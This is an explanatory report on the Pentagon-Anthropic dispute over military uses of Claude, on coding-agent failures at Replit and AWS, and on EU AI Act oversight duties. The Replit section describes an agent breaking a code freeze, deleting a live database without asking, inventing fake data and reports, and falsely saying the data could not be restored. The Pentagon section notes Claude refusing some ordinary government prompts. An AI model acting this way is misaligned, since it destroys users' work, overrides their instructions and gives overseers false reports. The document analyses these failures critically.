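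In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two restrictions described above. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

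On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon can't do without it. Amodei refused on 26 February. He agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said some uses went beyond what the technology could safely do.

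### What US policy requires

Even if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", autonomous weapons would still have been subject to the Pentagon's own policy. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing and, for most autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use in the field.

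The phrase does not specify what level of judgement is appropriate, or when a person must exercise it. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy tanks within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. She has judged the place, the time and the type of target, and the software picks each vehicle. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, that is level 7 or higher. Another commander might have an operator look at every vehicle before a drone fires, which is level 5. Both commanders could say that a human had exercised judgement over the use of force.

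Some of this vagueness is justified. A ship under attack by a dozen missiles has no time to wait for a person to approve each shot. In the terms of the deferral rule, the delay would do more harm than the person's better judgement could prevent. Waiting a minute before striking a parked vehicle often does little harm, while a mistaken strike can kill a family. The directive allows for both situations, and it exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review if a person supervises them. Anthropic's ban made no such distinction, although nobody in the dispute seems to have proposed using Claude for missile defence.

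The directive is also the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite without asking Congress. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" because it trusts the directive has no assurance that the same requirements will apply next year. The parties could have solved this by copying the existing requirements into the contract, where the Pentagon could not change them without the supplier's agreement.

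### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

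The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The wording of the laws explains much of what followed:

| | Section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
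| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

Judge Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also noted that the government's reasons had changed. Michael wrote his risk memo on the Monday after Hegseth's Friday announcement, and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government's lawyers eventually said such access was not the "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising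 it. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The D.C. Circuit applied the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk, because Anthropic builds limits into the model and these had already stopped some government users from completing tasks. At least one of those cases had little to do with war. The commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

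The majority did not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile parties, and that the majority had treated the open enforcement of a contract as a security threat.

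The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The majority thought the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. That would explain why it ended the relationship, but not why Hegseth also told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Lin's explanation better fits that instruction, which the government conceded no statute allowed.

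The exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet answered when Morse wrote on 20 November.

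### What a supplier controls after delivery

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Whether it could have exercised a veto depends on what it can do once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems:

| Means | Before delivery | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic can refuse to sell without them | They bind in law, but Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model or block a forbidden use |
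| Training | Anthropic shapes what the model will refuse | The refusals remain in the model, and Anthropic cannot change them remotely |
| Monitoring software | Anthropic can include tools that detect or stop harmful use | Claude Gov's tool records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can decline the contract | Anthropic can withhold the next version, but cannot switch off the one it has delivered |

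Anthropic can do far less to the Pentagon than to an ordinary user of Claude Code, whose auto mode it can turn off remotely. The usage policy works somewhat like the Hollywood studios' duty to disclose AI text, because the party that might break the rule also holds the evidence. Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

Training can limit what a model does even when its users are dishonest, but the model has to recognise what it is taking part in. An operator might ask Claude which of forty objects in a sensor report are armoured vehicles. The answer could go into an intelligence summary, which Anthropic permits, or straight to a drone that fires on each one. The request can look identical in both cases, because the difference lies in what other software and people do with the answer. A model that refused every such request could not do the permitted work. Training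 is therefore much better at preventing a task such as designing a chemical weapon than at ensuring that a person makes the final decision.

Anthropic does have influence over later versions. The Bot Mutiny report quotes the appeals court's response to the company's evidence about access, which was that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because a military that wants current technology has to accept new models, and each could come with new refusals. But the Pentagon and cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for use. These tests should reveal frequent refusals of ordinary military work, although they could miss rare ones. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why testing would not be enough.

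The Pentagon came to doubt Anthropic after an executive at the company questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, even though Anthropic had not stopped anything. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to this use. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask to find out, and in wartime the customer may take the question as a threat.

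### The case for public authority

The government's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Deciding which tasks a machine performs in war is part of deciding how to use force.
2. In a democracy, those decisions belong to elected leaders and the officials who answer to them, within the law.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from them.
4. A supplier of military AI should therefore accept every lawful use or stay out of the business.

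*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's majority as saying that the President and the Secretary of War are responsible for balancing the competing risks. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only brief in Washington on the government's side, objects to suppliers "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

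The first two steps are convincing, and Amodei accepted much the same principle in February. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. The third step is weaker, because a company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose does not stop the government from using another product for it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. If the Pentagon can replace Claude, Anthropic's refusal is a reason to end the contract, as Lin noted the government was free to do, but hardly a reason to treat the company as a saboteur.

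The government can reply that replacing Claude takes time, because contractors had built it into their own products. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. This worry justifies a demand for predictability. A fixed limit known to both sides beforehand can meet that demand, since commanders can plan around it. But Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. That arrangement could not provide predictability. The Pentagon's objection to it seems right, since no commander should have to call a software company during an attack.

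### The case for a maker's refusal

Anthropic's argument on weapons starts from what it knows about Claude:

1. A model's maker learns from training and testing where the model is likely to fail.
2. Anthropic judges that Claude cannot yet be relied on to wage lethal autonomous warfare.
3. A mistake in this use can kill people who have no say in the contract.
4. A maker may refuse to supply a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail with such results.

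Amodei told the Pentagon in an email that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

Software that scores well on a test may not be good enough when real targets are rare, because most of its alerts can be false, as with accurate CT software for appendicitis. If 10 of every 1,000 vehicles on a road are military and the software classifies 98% of each kind correctly, it will flag about 10 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones. Requiring a person's approval helps only to the extent that the person rejects the wrong targets, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands.

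The best objection is that the software should be compared with whoever would otherwise decide. In the same example, a tired soldier who mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones would flag about 50 of them, so civilians would be safer with the machine. Anthropic knows how Claude fails, but it doesn't know how well soldiers do with the Pentagon's sensors, and it cannot see how Claude performs in classified use. The Pentagon can measure both, so it is better placed than Anthropic to judge the second premise.

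That objection undermines an open-ended ban, because a judgement about the models of early 2026 may not hold for later models. But it does not oblige Anthropic to supply Claude for autonomous weapons before somebody has made the comparison. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", a reason that better models would not remove. A company can refuse work on moral grounds, but it then has to defend the refusal as a moral position, where its technical expertise gives it no special authority.

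If reliability is the real concern, a condition would work better than a ban. The contract could allow autonomous use in a specific weapon once Claude had outperformed trained operators in a test both sides accepted. The Pentagon would choose the task and run the test, and Anthropic would help set the standard. A private company would still have some influence over a military decision, but less than under a ban, and the Pentagon would know the terms before relying on the model.

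### The terms other suppliers face

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a memo from Amodei to his staff, published by The Information, described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on. Amodei called it "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge because he led a rival company that had just lost the Pentagon's business.

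Anthropic and OpenAI may have relied on different means to limit autonomous use. Anthropic wanted a contractual ban, which covers what the Pentagon does with the model's answers, but Anthropic could not enforce it technically. A safety layer, if it is software that checks requests or answers, can block some of them automatically. It would still have trouble distinguishing an intelligence summary from a list of drone targets unless it could also track how the answer was used. How well it limits the Pentagon also depends on whether OpenAI or the Pentagon can change it.

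Hegseth's January order leaves less room for contractual limits. A new supplier that accepts the "any lawful use" term cannot also keep a ban on lawful autonomous weapons unless the Pentagon grants an exception. A group of employees at Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

Software limits may also put suppliers at risk. The majority in Washington objected that Anthropic's restrictions could keep Claude from doing what the Pentagon wanted, and a rival's safety layer could do the same. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic likewise argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.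 A supplier can avoid that risk by accepting every lawful use, but then Congress and a directive that the Pentagon can revise would set the limits on autonomous weapons.

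## Two coding-agent failures and who answered for them

Replit sells a service that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, its AI agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down after engineers had used Kiro, the company's own coding agent, and Amazon blamed "user error".

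### The freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He spent about nine days building an app with Replit's agent, mostly by vibe coding, which means describing what he wanted and letting the agent write the code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Replit advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding and promoted the service to people with no coding skills.

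Professional developers normally keep two databases. The production database holds the live data, and the development database is a copy they can safely ruin. According to SaaStr's own account, Replit's apps used a single database for both purposes, so the agent could alter live data while experimenting. Replit had given the agent this access through the way it built the service, and Lemkin, its customer, had accepted it without knowing about it.

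Lemkin tried to take the permission back. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent not to act without his approval. The agent then deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The freeze was only text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's software locked the database when he typed it. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register quotes Lemkin using the same number about what seems to be another offence, the agent's invention of 4,000 fictional people, so perhaps not all eleven concerned the freeze. When Lemkin declared another freeze two days later, the agent broke it within seconds.

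Lemkin could have kept a separate backup, or kept real data out of a tool he had only just started to use. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data, a claim he could also have checked. Replit's rollback feature did restore it. The Stack, which had little sympathy for him, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide said rollback covered database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject.

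The agent also wrote a widely quoted confession that it had "panicked" and destroyed months of work in seconds, though Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week. The confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A language model asked to explain its own behaviour will write something plausible whether or not it is true, and the same agent had made the false statement about rollback.

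Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes, Fortune (2025) reports. He did not blame the customer. The most important change was to separate the development and live databases automatically and restrict the agent to the development one by default. The agent could still write and test software but no longer had standing access to live data. Replit also improved its restore function and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. That doubt seems right, though a freeze matters much less once the agent can't reach the data.

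### The outage at AWS

The facts are harder to establish at AWS because the main account comes from unnamed employees and the company rejects much of it. The Financial Times published that account in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises it. Amazon answered in a public statement, and a spokesperson gave further details to GeekWire and The Stack.

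| Point in dispute | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role caused a brief interruption |
| How serious it was | A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours | One service, which tracks customers' cloud spending, failed in one region, and no customer enquired about it |
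| What Kiro was allowed to do | Everything its operator could do, without a second person's approval | Kiro asks before any action by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Whether it had happened before | At least two outages involved AI tools | The second event took place elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS |
| The cause | Engineers let an agent work without intervention, with "entirely foreseeable" results | User error, with AI tools involved by coincidence |

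Much of what the two sides say can be true at once, because they are talking about different kinds of permission. A role is a set of powers attached to a computer account, such as the power to delete a system, whereas an approval prompt concerns a single action. To delete the environment, Kiro needed a role that allowed it and either a person's approval or a setting that let it proceed without one. Amazon explained the role but didn't say in its statement whether Kiro requested approval. If it did, the engineer approved the deletion, possibly with as little thought as the testers who approved Anthropic's planted commands. Otherwise, somebody had changed the default. The Financial Times' sources support this second version.

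Amazon's claim of coincidence also depends on something it leaves out. The chance of an outage like this one is roughly

$$P(\text{outage}) = P(\text{role too broad}) \times P(\text{destructive action} \mid \text{role too broad})$$

Amazon is right that a role can grant too much access whether or not anyone uses AI. But AI still matters if an agent with that access is more likely than an engineer to delete the whole environment. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its public statement doesn't include the number of mistakes per task with or without AI, so outsiders can't check.

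Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff more training. The Decoder thinks these measures are hard to reconcile with a diagnosis of user error. That is a little unfair, since peer review is a common remedy for human mistakes. But the new rule suggests that company policy had previously let one engineer, or one engineer's agent, change a live system alone.

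How much the review helps depends on who counts as a peer and whether the rule covers an agent's access, and The Stack noted that AWS specified neither. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two reviewers were each as inattentive as those testers and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop only about 25%. AWS engineers may be more careful because they have much more to lose than the testers did, but a second reviewer may also relax because the first has already looked.

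### The disputed sign-off at Amazon's shop

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, planned to require senior staff to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Reports about Amazon often mention this stricter rule, but Amazon denies that it exists. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both the newspaper's report and the denial.

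Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained an internal note in which Treadwell acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes as a factor.

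Amazon clearly planned some extra scrutiny, but whether that ever included mandatory senior sign-off is still disputed. The wiki incident also shows a limit of such a rule. The AI tool couldn't change anything itself, and the engineer acted on its advice, so a senior colleague who reviewed only AI-written code would never have seen the change. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to defend because the bad advice came from an AI tool. Its stronger explanation was that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than they should have.

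### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage, and found people serving a similar function. The public or the company holds someone responsible who had only limited control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, adds in its summary that this can happen by accident or on purpose, and that it protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

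Replit could have made Lemkin the moral crumple zone. He was the person at the keyboard, he had put real data into an experimental app, and he had not read the guide. His control was also as limited as Elish's concept requires, because he could neither separate the databases nor enforce the freeze. Replit could do both, and it accepted the blame, though Lemkin took some himself over the shared database. Replit may have accepted it partly because Lemkin had a large audience and posted about each step as it happened, and it might have responded differently to a customer with few followers.

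The AWS outage fits better. Amazon blamed a user and cleared its tool, Kiro, which it also sells to customers, as GeekWire observed. Kiro's reputation therefore had commercial value, unlike the engineer's. It is less certain that the engineer had little control. She could have kept the agent off a live system or read its proposed change before it ran. But Amazon was responsible for some of the conditions she worked under. Her role gave her broader access than expected, and no rule required her to consult a colleague. Amazon's leaders had also set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week and tracked who did, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

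It isn't clear who "the user" is, because the person who ran Kiro and the person who configured the role may be different people, and Amazon's phrase covers both. Amazon named nobody, and none of these reports mentions any punishment, so the phrase may have done the engineer little harm. If Kiro never asked before it deleted the environment, the outage is a fairly clear case of what Elish describes. If it asked and the engineer clicked yes, the blame is partly deserved, although it would still leave out the managers who let one click authorize the deletion.

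### How authority came apart from accountability

The framework that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in February 2026, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, would transfer authority, responsibility and accountability together. In both accidents the three ended up with different parties:

| | Replit | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the agent its task | Lemkin | An engineer |
| Who determined what it could reach | Replit | Whoever configured the role, and AWS if Kiro inherited it |
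| Who could make it ask first | Lemkin in words, Replit in software | The engineer in Kiro's settings, AWS by policy |
| Who accepted or received the blame | Replit, and in part Lemkin | An unnamed user |
| Who suffered the loss | SaaStr, until it recovered the data | AWS and its customers in one region |

For long chains of delegation, *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that each party answer to the one above it for everything it took on, including work it passed further down. If the deletion had harmed one of the 1,206 executives, SaaStr would answer to the executive and Replit would answer to SaaStr. Replit might in turn have a claim against the company whose model it used. This is sensible and close to how subcontracting already works, but a single contract that disclaims liability can break the chain. In the AWS case, Amazon sold the service to the customer, employed the engineer and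 made the agent, so responsibility to customers stayed within the company even if the failure was "user error".

The framework is more useful on what should happen before an accident. It gives deleting a database as an example of a task that is hard to undo and so needs stricter limits than, say, drafting an email. For such tasks it proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take on full liability for whatever follows or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Lemkin was trying to create something like this when he told the agent to wait for his approval, but he could only do so through a written instruction.

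Another proposal is to give an agent only the few permissions its task requires, never all those of whoever delegates to it. This is the best answer to Amazon's defence that the engineer's role was too broad by mistake. Even if it was, an agent with its own narrow role would not have inherited the mistake, and the environment would have survived both the misconfiguration and Kiro's choice. If the Financial Times' sources are right that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, the agent automatically received the engineer's excess permissions.

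The framework's weak point is the idea that an agent can assume liability. An AI agent owns nothing and can't be sued, so a company has to be liable for it. The researchers suggest deposits that an agent would forfeit if it failed, but the rules would need to specify who supplies the money. They present the framework as a proposal and have not tested it on a working system. Its narrow permissions would also bring back two problems from Claude Code, the work of configuring each job and the fatigue of answering repeated requests for more access.

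### How typical the accidents are

*Babysitting AI Agents* gives some idea of how often people complain about behaviour like this. Its researchers, mostly at Microsoft, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected. They found 4,367 posts with 6,623 such failures and sorted these into 23 categories. Lemkin's account seems to contain at least four of them:

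| What Lemkin reported | Category | Share of all reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made changes during the freeze | Instruction violation | 13.0% |
| It covered up bugs with fake reports | Execution misrepresentation | 10.3% |
| It deleted live data without asking | Under-escalation | 4.2% |
| It denied that rollback would work | Tooling misrepresentation | 3.1% |

Each part of the accident is familiar, and ignored instructions are the second most common complaint, after agents that keep running without making progress. But the combination is rare. *Babysitting AI Agents* found four or more categories in only 2.6% of the posts that described a failure. The taxonomy does not record how much damage a failure did, so an agent that ignored a request for shorter variable names could count the same as one that wiped a database.

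These percentages are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail. The researchers also showed examples of each failure to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had encountered. The Reddit ranking had almost no correlation (0.03) with what these users reported. The users thought that the more serious failures, including under-escalation, were also harder to notice. The accidents that make the news, such as an emptied database, are easy to notice, so they may not be representative of the harmful ones.

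The AWS outage is harder to classify. The Financial Times describes an agent that took a drastic step without asking, which looks like under-escalation. Amazon blames a badly configured role, which fits no category because the taxonomy covers only the conduct of agents. The taxonomy can't show which account is right.

The longer-term remedies users choose are more worrying. People who had experienced a failure most often suggested giving the agent new instructions (36% of their suggestions), while people who had only imagined one were more inclined to change the agent's permissions. The researchers interpret this as experienced users being pragmatic, and for small annoyances they probably are. For anything irreversible, changing permissions is the better idea, because instructions can fail, as they did for Lemkin.

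### What the law says about blaming the machine

A company might prefer to blame the AI itself, as Air Canada came close to doing. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly suggested that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. When he asked for the money, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said this argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission".

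Lerners, a Canadian law firm, explains how the case met the test that the tribunal applied. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, it negligently gave him untrue or misleading information through its chatbot, and he lost money by relying on it. He received $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

People often cite the case, but it is a weak precedent and matters mainly because the argument failed so completely. This tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to fellow legal scholars as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman (2024), a lawyer, treats it as a modest extension of older rules about pre-programmed tools.

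The test would also be of limited help to Lemkin. Replit's agent told him something false about rollback, and he believed it. But he recovered the data soon afterwards, so he would struggle to show much loss from the false statement. The deletion was an act, not advice, so a claim over it would have to rest on his contract with Replit or on ordinary negligence. The outcome could then depend heavily on the company's terms of service, as it might for Doctronic's patients in Utah.

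Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Both accidents happened before the law took effect. If an executive listed in the SaaStr database sued over a similar deletion today, neither Replit, which built the agent, nor SaaStr, which used it, could defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

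Under AB 316, a defendant can still deny that its system caused the harm, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or someone else's fault. The law would not have affected Amazon's defence, because Amazon never claimed that Kiro acted by itself and argued that the use of AI was irrelevant. Suppose another company buys a coding agent, gives its own engineer overly broad permissions, and loses its customers' records when the agent deletes them. The agent's maker could not defend itself by blaming the agent, but it could still blame the engineer. AB 316 therefore rules out the defence that Air Canada tried, but still allows a company to shift blame to a person in the moral crumple zone.

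The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress in late 2026, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the same example, the customers who lost their records would be third parties and could hold the developer liable. The company that bought the agent might not count as a third party, and Lemkin was in the same position as that company. Lawmakers would also need to decide who counts as the developer when one firm trains the model and another builds the agent on it, as is usual, and whether a deletion is still unintended if a tired engineer approved it.

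Developers can fairly object that they do not configure their customers' roles, and that customers may become careless if someone else always bears the losses. But a developer can change a dangerous default for every customer at once. Each Replit customer, acting alone, could only have typed another warning to the agent, whereas Replit announced its new database arrangement within 72 hours, according to SaaStr.

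## The EU AI Act: who must arrange human oversight

After the AWS outage, outsiders could only argue about whether the agent, the engineer or the company's own rules had failed. EU legislators tried to settle part of that question in advance with the AI Act. For uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk, the company that markets a system must build it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people to do so. These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. For software used in hiring, they now start on 2 December 2027.

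### One ranking tool and three companies

Suppose the router firm wants ten more people for its support desk and gets 400 applications. It buys a tool that scores and ranks every applicant. The vendor made the tool by fine-tuning a general model from a large AI developer, and sells it under its own name.

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI meant to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as an example. Even when a recruiter makes the final decision, a tool may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk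 AI*. The Act has exceptions for minor preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people, and scoring applicants is profiling.

Each of the three companies has its own duties:

| Company | Role in the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
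| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Design the tool for human oversight, manage its risks, document and assess it before sale, monitor it afterwards |
| Router firm | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people, monitor the tool, keep its logs, inform workers and applicants |

Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. None of a model developer's duties is specific to hiring.

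The vendor assesses its own tool. Biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The FDA saw test results for Aidoc's CT software before it was used, but no authority will see the ranking tool's results before an employer uses it unless that authority asks for them.

### What the vendor must build

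The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the oversight rule. The vendor must supply the tool in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things. The examples in the table are possible ways to comply, since the Act prescribes none:

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A warning that the vendor never tested the tool on applications in Polish |
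| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that hides the score until the recruiter has noted her own opinion |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of whether 82 is a probability, a percentile or neither |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | A button that moves an applicant up the list |
| Interrupt the system safely | A stop function that keeps all applications intact |

All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The vendor may also choose between building a safeguard into the tool and describing one for the employer to carry out. An instruction in the manual such as "read the lowest-ranked applications before rejecting anyone" could count as an oversight measure. This would leave all the work to the employer, and it could take several days per vacancy.

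The Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name, but it requires little of providers. They must enable people to remain aware of the bias, but don't have to show that people resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also object that the rule focuses on providers, although the overseer's working conditions contribute to the bias. They doubt that anyone can enforce a duty concerning another person's awareness. A regulator can check that a warning appears on the screen, but not whether a recruiter reading her 200th application still thinks about it.

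Article 14 sets a number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to police, border or asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do a great deal of harm in these uses.

### What the employer must do

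The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the deployer, which here is the router firm. Its central duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The firm must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. After a serious incident, the firm must tell the vendor first and then the authorities.

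The word "authority" matters most here, because a recruiter may have an override button and still not dare to press it if her manager asks her to justify every use, or if she has to fill ten posts by Friday. The Act lets the firm decide how to organise oversight, and sets no maximum number of applications per person and no minimum time for each. A firm could assign one well-trained recruiter to 400 applications in one afternoon and argue that it had complied. A regulator might well disagree and say that she lacked the necessary support.

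An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and it must also tell job applicants that they are subject to one. These duties give workers and applicants only a right to information. Workers who want to change how the tool works would need bargaining power like the screenwriters' or a stronger right under national law.

### When the customer becomes the provider

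The roles are not fixed. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. The router firm could therefore end up in either role:

| What the router firm does | Likely provider of the ranking system |
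|---|---|
| Uses the vendor's tool as sold | Vendor |
| Offers the tool to other employers under its own brand | Router firm |
| Retrains the tool on its own past hires, which the vendor never planned for | Router firm, if this is a substantial modification |
| Has its support-desk assistant rank applicants, though the assistant's maker clearly excluded such uses | Router firm |
| Does the same with an assistant whose maker advertises it for recruitment | The assistant's maker |

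The fourth row should worry ordinary companies. The router firm's manager can turn the assistant into a ranking tool by writing a paragraph of instructions, just as she could let it send refunds. Her firm would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment for a product it didn't build.

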